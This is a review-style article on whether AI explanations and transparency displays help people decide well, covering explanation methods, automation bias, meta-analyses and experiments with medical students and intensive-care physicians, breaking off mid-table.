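# Do AI explanations help people decide? Transparency displays and the limits of relying on careful reasoning

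## What are transparency displays, and what are they meant to do?

A transparency display is any part of an interface that shows how an automated system works, why it recommends something, what it expects to happen or how sure it is. Designers build such displays into decision aids, programs that recommend a diagnosis, a loan decision or a route and leave the final choice to a person. They hope that people who can see the reasons for a recommendation will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers in two fields, explainable AI and the human factors of automation, have tested that hope, and their results partly conflict.

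*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a transparency display. Participants saw a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, and had to send the better one. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could spot the vehicle, and the weight given to each factor changed from mission to mission. A program called the Recommender labelled the vehicle it recommended Plan A and the other Plan B. In the fuller version of the display, a table beside the recommendation marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor. Three bar charts showed how it had reached each score, with details such as a symbol for rain on the route and the number it had added or subtracted for rain. Participants then accepted the advice by choosing Plan A or overrode it by choosing Plan B.

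The Recommender was wrong on one mission in five. Sometimes it missed a factor on a vehicle's path, so its symbol appeared on the map but not on the bar. Sometimes it included the factor but got the size of the effect wrong. A patient participant could in principle catch these errors by comparing the charts with the map. The experimenters also planted harmless errors in a tenth of the missions where the advice was correct, so that finding an error was not in itself a reason to switch to Plan B.

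### The main kinds of display

Few decision aids show their working so fully. Most instead offer an explanation in a narrower sense, which is the part of a transparency display that gives reasons for a specific piece of advice.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the two best-known methods. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes small random changes to the case at hand, which yields a set of near neighbours. It then fits a simple linear model that mimics the original model's outputs on those neighbours, and the weights of the linear model serve as the explanation. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The credit for input $i$ is

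$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the inputs in $S$ are known. In words: add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output moves when input $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and account balance, and the average applicant scores 50. For one applicant, the expected score is 60 given income alone, 40 given the balance alone, and 45 given both. Adding income raises the score by 10 if it is added first and by 5 if it is added after the balance, so income is credited with the average, +7.5. Adding the balance lowers the score by 10 or 15, so its credit is −12.5. The two credits sum to −5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. A loan officer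 would see a bar pointing up for income and a longer bar pointing down for the balance.

For images, the usual transparency display is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions that mattered most to the result. On a chest X-ray, it might show a red patch over the lower left lung. This is similar to feature attribution, but with parts of the picture in place of inputs such as income and balance.

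A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Formally, if the model scores the applicant $x_0$ below the threshold $t$, the counterfactual is a nearby point $x_C$ with $f(x_C) \geq t$. There are usually many such points. The paper recommends that lenders consider offering several, because the smallest change is not always the most useful to know.

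An explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the current one, without showing the model's calculations. A loan officer might see four earlier applicants with similar finances for whom the model gave the same result, and reason by comparing the new applicant with them.

A confidence score is a transparency display but not an explanation, since it gives no reasons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used one in an experiment where people saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested substitutes and showed the estimated carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour for each. In one condition, a line of text gave the AI's confidence as a percentage, but only when that confidence was low.

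Narrative explanations are written in fluent prose, usually by a large language model. For the loan above, the explanation might read: "The applicant's income is sound, but their savings would not cover a missed month's pay." *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-explanation when the model is writing about its own output. Such a paragraph is easier to read than a bar chart, but it is another model output, and no fixed formula ties it to the computation behind the advice. The other methods have a milder form of this problem. LIME's linear model, for instance, only approximates the original model, so an explanation can misdescribe the system even when the advice is good.

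People who supervise machines over minutes or hours need more than reasons for a single output. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an operator's display should contain, in a model that most researchers shorten to SAT. They wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory and adapted it from an older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, grasps what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The SAT model has three levels:

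| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map for a planned route, which turns solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | Vehicle icons that grow with speed of arrival and fade if the vehicle lacks the right equipment |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, with its uncertainty | A chance of mission success, with a confidence interval |

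The level 2 icons let an operator see at a glance why the plan doesn't use the nearest vehicle. Operators don't have to go through the levels in order. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. In the vehicle experiment, the plain display corresponded roughly to level 1 and the fuller one to all three levels.

### Cockpits, control rooms and black boxes

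The SAT model comes out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field worried about opaque automation well before machine learning became common, because operators in process plants and cockpits were already supervising systems they could not follow. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a company installs a control computer because it does the work better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the operator has to check the computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge argued, the computer must use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even where these are not the most efficient.

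Airline pilots had the same complaint when automated flight control was new. According to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, the researcher Earl Wiener heard crews in the cockpit ask what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into the present state, and what would happen next. The 737 MAX accidents show how dangerous it can be to leave those questions unanswered. Pulling back on the control column stopped the motor pushing the nose down if the autopilot was at fault, but not if the cause was MCAS, a new automatic system. Pilots had no way to tell which system was at work, and the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that MCAS existed.

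In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) use the word observability for what those pilots lacked, the ability to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. They pair it with directability, the power to step in and redirect the automation. Later writers mostly say "transparency", which, somewhat confusingly, can also mean that a tool is so smooth that its user forgets it is there. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish that sense, "seeing-through" a system, from "seeing-into" it, which is what human-factors research on transparency is about. Across the 17 controlled experiments they found, about half of them on military tasks, the overall trend favoured transparency.

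Explainable AI, or XAI, began with the problem of explaining how a model reaches its conclusions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) notes that programmers of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, had already built in ways to explain a conclusion. Machine learning made this harder, because a neural network has no list of rules to print out. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme that brought the field into the mainstream, under a name that dates from the days of expert systems. Its stated aim, quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. European data protection law added legal pressure by requiring that people affected by automated decisions receive meaningful information about the logic involved.

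These origins still affect what each field builds. Human-factors researchers began by asking what a trained operator needed to see, while XAI researchers began by asking what they could extract from an opaque model. Liao and Varshney report the criticism that XAI researchers often relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Human-factors experiments tend to test a display that someone monitors through a long series of missions or a continuous process, while XAI experiments tend to test a few lines or bars attached to a single prediction.

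### Two kinds of thinking

Whether any of these displays helps depends on how people use them, which most XAI researchers explain with dual-process theory, the idea that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and intuitive and relies on habits and rules of thumb. System 2, also called deliberative reasoning, is slow, effortful and analytic. In the vehicle task, a person uses System 1 if they choose Plan A because the Recommender has been right all morning, and System 2 if they check each symbol on the map against the bar chart. Psychologists dispute how cleanly the two separate, but the distinction is useful for describing the kind of thinking an interface requires.

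Buçinca and colleagues stress that System 1 handles most daily decisions well and that much of expertise consists of good shortcuts built up over years. However, explanations normally call for System 2 thinking, which people can choose not to do.

### Relying on advice and trusting it

A person who can accept or override advice can err by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting correct advice (underreliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Parasuraman and Riley called them misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper that human-factors researchers still cite for those terms.

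| | The person accepts | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (disuse) |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance (misuse) | Appropriate reliance |

Chen and colleagues point out that a person can rightly reject bad advice and then choose another wrong answer, a case the table leaves out. This can't happen when there are only two vehicles to choose from, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

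Both errors cause harm outside the laboratory. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Being more sceptical of advice helps only if people can tell which recommendations are bad, and a transparency display is supposed to give them that ability. If advice is right 80% of the time over 150 missions, someone who accepts all of it gets 120 right, and all 30 errors are overreliance. Someone who overrides 30 recommendations at random will, on average, reject 24 good ones and catch 6 bad ones, which leaves 102 right.

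Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of information. It is a habit of mind, whereas overreliance is an outcome on a particular case. The participant who accepts everything may never look at the map but will still be right on 120 of the 150 missions, and those correct decisions don't reveal the habit.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that usually, but not always, follows from trust. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it is not worth the effort. So higher trust scores on a questionnaire are not evidence that people decide better, or even differently.

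Transparency displays are meant to calibrate trust rather than simply increase it. Lee and See use calibration to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, so calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Chen and colleagues state that transparency should not necessarily be expected to raise trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower it.

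### From explanation to decision

In a model proposed by Hoffman and colleagues, a good explanation satisfies the user and helps them form a sound mental model of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They offered this as a hypothesis to test, but many designers have in effect taken it for granted. According to Buçinca and colleagues, most explainable systems implicitly assume that people will engage analytically with each explanation and use its content to sort sound suggestions from faulty ones.

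For that assumption to hold, the person must notice the explanation, read it, understand it, be able to use it to judge the advice, and act on that judgement. If each of these five conditions held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The figures are invented, but they show how a display with no glaring fault could still do little.

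The early links can fail because a person doesn't notice a panel at the edge of the screen, or notices it but skips it because reading takes effort and the last ten recommendations were fine. Buçinca and colleagues think something like the second failure is common, and that people form a general view of how competent the AI is instead of weighing each explanation.

A careful reader can still misunderstand a correct explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank and cannot get a loan. The counterfactual explanation suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to get a raise, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that being older and earning more won't hurt her chances. She may also assume that a balance above $14,000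 would do just as well. But the counterfactual only guarantees approval for a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000. If the model has a jagged decision boundary, it may refuse her even when her details are close to those. She can't tell from the explanation whether the bank uses such a model.

The fourth link requires more than understanding the explanation. A doctor may understand that a heat map marks the lower left lung as decisive and still not know whether the shadow there is a tumour. More generally, Liao and Varshney point out that people must be able to judge whether a model's reasoning is flawed to rely on it appropriately, and they may lack the knowledge to do so. The vehicle display was unusual because the map gave participants an independent record to check the charts against. The last link can fail if a person reaches a sound judgement but doesn't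 act on it, for instance because time runs out.

Researchers test different links in different ways. Eye-tracking and click records can show whether people notice an explanation and spend time on it. Comprehension questions test the third link, as does a common exercise in which people predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Liao and Varshney warn that doing well in that exercise may not predict better decisions on real tasks, which is what we would expect if the fourth link were weak.

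Experiments on decisions measure only the final decision. They usually compare people who see a recommendation with an explanation to people who see the same recommendation without one. If the two groups do equally well, the comparison cannot show at which step the explanation failed to help. A gain in accuracy is ambiguous too, because an explanation may simply make people accept more of the system's recommendations. When the system is right more often than they are, accepting more of its advice will raise their accuracy even if they never read the explanation. To tell whether the explanation helped people judge the advice, an experimenter has to count decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

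## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's advice alone?

People who receive an AI's advice with an explanation usually decide better than people who work unaided. That comparison doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because the advice might have helped just as much without it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. Participants were right 37.0% of the time when they first answered by themselves, 49.8% when they answered again after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% when they answered a third time after seeing an explanation. If only the first and last answers had been recorded, explained advice would have appeared to raise accuracy by nearly 12 points, although the whole gain came from the advice.

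Many early results in favour of explanations are open to a similar objection. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight studies in which people did better with an AI that explained its advice. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people did with its help, so they could have gained simply by following it more often. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

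Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 users in which the AI was about as good as the people. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They picked the items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, close to how people scored alone in pilot tests. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

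The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or, for the law school questions, a sentence or two written by a human expert. On the beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy without an explanation and 88% when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. This was a demanding test because the confidence score already gave people a hint about when to be careful.

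### Haag's meta-analysis

Pooling many experiments helps detect small effects that a single one can miss. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier meta-analysis of the same question. Each article had to report an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples. The experiment also needed a control group that received either no help or the AI's advice alone. Each group had to contain different people, because someone who tries both versions may carry over what they learned from the first.

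Each decision also had to be either right or wrong, so the findings apply to classification tasks, such as sorting reviews, and not to estimating a price or ranking candidates. Haag left out experiments that gave explanations only after the decision or asked people to predict the model's output instead of doing the task. Haag also excluded articles without a usable standard deviation.

Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference,

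$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

where the two $\bar{x}$ terms are the groups' average accuracies and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. This puts experiments with easy and hard tasks on a common scale. Compared with people who had no support, people with explained advice did better by 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.76. Compared with people who saw the advice alone, they did better by 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The second comparison drew on 7,706 participants.

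An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who saw only the advice about 52 or 53 times in 100. With no effect, the figure would be 50, and with an effect of 0.52 it would be about 64. The gain in percentage points depends on how much accuracy varies between people. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, the standard deviation was five or six points among people with AI help, so an effect of 0.09 would be about half a point, or one extra correct decision in 200. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the gain would be a little over one point.

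Haag then checked how far the result depended on which experiments went into it:

| Experiments included | Effect of adding an explanation to the advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| All except those at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Only those at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| All except five outlying results | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
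| Similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Risk of bias means flaws in design or reporting that could distort a result. For example, some researchers gave no details of how they assigned people to groups, and others excluded participants after assigning them. The four studies at high risk had an average effect of 0.28, more than five times that of the seventeen at low risk. Without those four, the interval includes zero. The data still fit either no gain or a small one, but the average explanation is very unlikely to add anything close to the half a standard deviation that people gain from explained advice as a whole.

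A direct test found no significant difference between the explanation types ($p = 0.49$), and their intervals overlap heavily. The separate figures for each type therefore don't support the conclusion that feature attribution works and counterfactuals don't. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual, for example, might help someone explore how to change an outcome but be of little use to someone sorting cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not measure fit, so this remains a conjecture.

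Haag also measured heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that chance differences between samples don't explain. It was 86% in the comparison with unaided people and 50% in the comparison with advice alone. Removing five of the 68 results in the second comparison cut its heterogeneity to 15% and left the average almost unchanged. So, at least for overall accuracy, the small average is not the result of many large successes and many large failures cancelling out. Haag attributes the few experiments that stand out to differences in context.

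Haag's "advice alone" baseline included some conditions in which people also saw a confidence score. If the score helped them, the comparison would understate what explanations add to a bare recommendation. Haag's measure also excludes other possible benefits, such as faster decisions or learning that carries over to later tasks.

### Earlier and broader meta-analyses

The earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered nine articles. It found an effect of 0.59 compared with unaided people and 0.07 compared with advice alone (interval −0.15 to 0.30), and concluded that explanations had no significant effect beyond the advice. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is nearly the same but has a narrower interval, so the change from "no significant effect" to "a small effect" mostly reflects more data.

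Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a form of explanation, whereas Haag sometimes counted it as part of the baseline. The two estimates are still very close, which is some evidence that the result does not depend mainly on how confidence scores are treated. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Based on their data, a designer adding an explanation to a new system could not have ruled out either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

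*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two, human or AI, by 0.23. Complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either does alone, was not the norm, but it did appear on average where the person was better than the AI to begin with. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

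The same researchers have since built a pipeline of AI agents that keeps such an analysis up to date for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 results from 420 papers. This time, gains over unaided people were larger where the AI gave an explanation ($p = 0.002$).

| Meta-analysis | Against unaided people | Against advice alone | Against the better of human or AI |
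|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07 | not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 0.64 | not measured | −0.23 |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 | not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 0.53 | not measured | −0.35 |

The newest finding, which appears to favor explanations, comes from comparing different experiments. The experiments with explanations may also have used stronger AI systems or different tasks, and the researchers say their analysis can't isolate the contribution of any one feature. They also found larger gains where the AI was better than the people, which could produce the same pattern if stronger systems were more likely to come with explanations. Haag avoids this problem by comparing people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who did not.

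The effect of explanations may also depend on whether people get feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and noted which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, while with both it did better by 0.30, though the interval for that second figure (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explained recommendation.

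The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none of the researchers varied it within an experiment. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each review whether they had been right. These participants did better than both the AI and unaided people, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but those who saw no explanations did just as well as those who did.

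### How equal accuracy can hide opposite effects

Even within one experiment, average accuracy can stay still while people's behaviour changes a great deal. Suppose an AI is right in a share $p$ of cases. A person accepts a share $a$ of its right advice and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong advice. If there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always means choosing the right one, so

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

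Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use an equivalent formula to argue that researchers should report reliance and accuracy separately. As an illustration with invented figures, take an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases and three groups of people who use it:

| Group | $a$ | $r$ | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
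|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| With an explanation that persuades | 0.95 | 0.10 | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| With an explanation that raises doubts | 0.85 | 0.50 | 68 | 10 | 78 |

People who saw the persuasive explanation accepted 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, while people who saw the other explanation accepted 10. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this difference, because neither explanation changed accuracy. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one, the second explanation is better.

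All three groups also did worse than someone who accepted all the advice and got 80 right. To beat the AI, a person must make more correct rejections than mistaken ones: $(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-a)$. With $p = 0.8$, they must be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. People in the third group were a little over three times as likely (0.50 against 0.15). They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to improve on an AI that was right so often.

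The formula also shows how accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose an explanation makes people accept more advice of both kinds, by the same amount $d$. Accuracy then changes by

$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With $p = 0.8$, a five-point rise in acceptance adds three points of accuracy, even though people have become no better at spotting errors. At $p = 0.5$ it adds nothing. Haag's small average gain could come from either source, because the figures don't separate right advice from wrong.

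### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Bansal and colleagues found that on the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, the explanation helped people when the AI was wrong. They point out that most people could get those particular reviews right unaided, which fits the idea that explanations help where people can check the advice for themselves.

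More recent experiments also suggest that explanations make people accept more advice without making them more selective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result for prose explanations, which raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. That would raise the accuracy of someone who was right 60% of the time to about 63.5%, though the interval around the estimate extends down to no effect.

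The gain in that experiment did not come from catching more errors. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. There was also no sign that explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies of automation bias, likewise concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or curb the bias.

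#### Medical students and diagnoses

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 15 cases to each of 257 medical students in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in China. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half the students saw only the advice. The others also saw the clinical reasoning behind it, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis. The students were paid under a rule that rewarded them most for stating their true beliefs. The AI was right 73.4% of the time.

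Accuracy in this experiment means the probability that a student placed on the correct diagnosis, so it can change when students become more or less confident, even if they keep the same diagnosis. When the AI was right, average accuracy was 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one, a loss of 4.9 points. The paper's abstract instead gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Because the AI was right in most cases, explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points.

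To find out whether the students relied on the AI too much, Khanna and colleagues worked out how accurate each student must have assumed it to be. If a student gives a diagnosis a probability $q$ and an AI with accuracy $\mu$ then recommends it, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives a new probability of

$$\frac{q\,\mu}{q\,\mu + (1-q)\,\dfrac{1-\mu}{4}}$$

on the assumption that the AI's errors fall evenly on the four other diagnoses. A student who begins with 20% on every diagnosis should end up at exactly $\mu$, which is about 73% here. If the student moves to 88% instead, they are treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

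Students who saw no explanations already overestimated the AI. They treated it as 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, the figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%, and the gap between them grew only from 8.1 to 9.0 percentage points. This is close to the uniform shift in the formula above, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right but doesn't make anyone better at catching its mistakes.

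The effect was strongest where the advice could change a student's mind. Explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student's first diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong. They made almost no difference when both were right. It seems that explanations made students who disagreed with the AI more likely to accept its diagnosis, whether or not it was right.

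With the same gains and losses, explanations would still improve accuracy on average for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. But that calculation gives every percentage point equal weight. A hospital might reasonably care more about the cases in which a student gave up a correct diagnosis because of an explanation, since the human check on the AI had been working until then.

#### Car prices

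Accepting advice more often improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, so explanations also need testing without that advantage. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes a 2025 online experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers trained a model that was right 98% of the time, then altered some of its inputs so that participants saw correct advice in only half the cases. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations, which showed how much features of the car raised or lowered the estimate. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct.

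Matschak and colleagues counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI's. On average, participants made 0.60 changes from wrong to right and almost exactly one from right to wrong. The AI's advice therefore caused more errors than it corrected, as one might expect if people were better than chance before seeing it.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was and how far they held it responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings in a statistical model of how explanations might affect harmful changes. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Higher transparency ratings went with fewer harmful changes once the other two ratings were held constant (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also went with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that it was responsible,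 and both of these went with more harmful changes:

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations of how an AI works may help people resist its errors, but also make the AI seem competent and accountable, which encourages people to defer to it. They found no comparable ways that explanations lead to helpful changes.

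The experiment gives this account only limited support, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Being given explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with making harmful changes and 0.039 with making helpful ones. With 200 participants, neither is distinguishable from zero. The larger coefficients link people's ratings to their own behaviour, but the behaviour may partly have influenced the ratings, since someone who has just deferred to the AI several times may justify this by rating it as competent. Matschak and colleagues also did not track what participants looked at, so some of those who deferred to the AI may never have studied the SHAP chart.

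## Do people look at explanations and read them?

An explanation can't help someone who never looks at it. Researchers have studied how often people look by tracking their eyes, timing their decisions and letting them choose whether to open an explanation.

### Complacency as a problem of attention

Human-factors researchers began by studying a related failure, complacency, in which operators stop monitoring the automation. For a long time, they studied it separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

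Complacency appeared when operators' manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. For example, an operator might have to steer a vehicle and manage its fuel while an automated system monitors the engine. Steering needs constant input and the automated system doesn't, so the operator only glances at it occasionally. This is sensible as long as the system works, but if it fails, the operator may not notice.

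Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

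Experience with a reliable aid can lead people to check it less. In their model, an operator who skips a check and suffers no harm becomes more likely to skip the next one. A reliable aid rarely makes the errors that would interrupt this habit. If an aid is right 99% of the time, someone who has stopped checking has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 recommendations without meeting an error ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$).

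This account poses a problem for designers of transparency displays, because an explanation may draw attention away from the information a person needs to check the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. When the prototype showed explanations for its advice, the median share of time participants spent looking at the advice area rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and they looked less at the shift plan. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That saves work if the advice is sound, but if it is wrong, people have relied on the system's reasons in place of some of their own search for errors, which is close to the definition of automation bias.

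### Gaze in a simulated intensive-care unit

Physicians treating a very sick patient have good reason to check advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed each patient hourly doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses on a large screen and could change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

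The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs. One example was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis, so the researchers chose errors that most specialists would recognise. Other doctors who tested the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

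Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, since the colleague would probably have rejected the unsafe dose. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% counts only recommendations that physicians stopped themselves, so the matching figure for unsafe recommendations is 83%. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might stop fewer unsafe recommendations if the errors were less extreme. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then argued for the AI's dose up to three times, and two physicians, both junior, gave in.

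The screen showed four explanations alongside each recommendation. One described in words how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most influential facts about the patient and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where the physicians looked. This was the same experiment, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence, and only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable eye-tracking data. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot:

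| Average fixations per case | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
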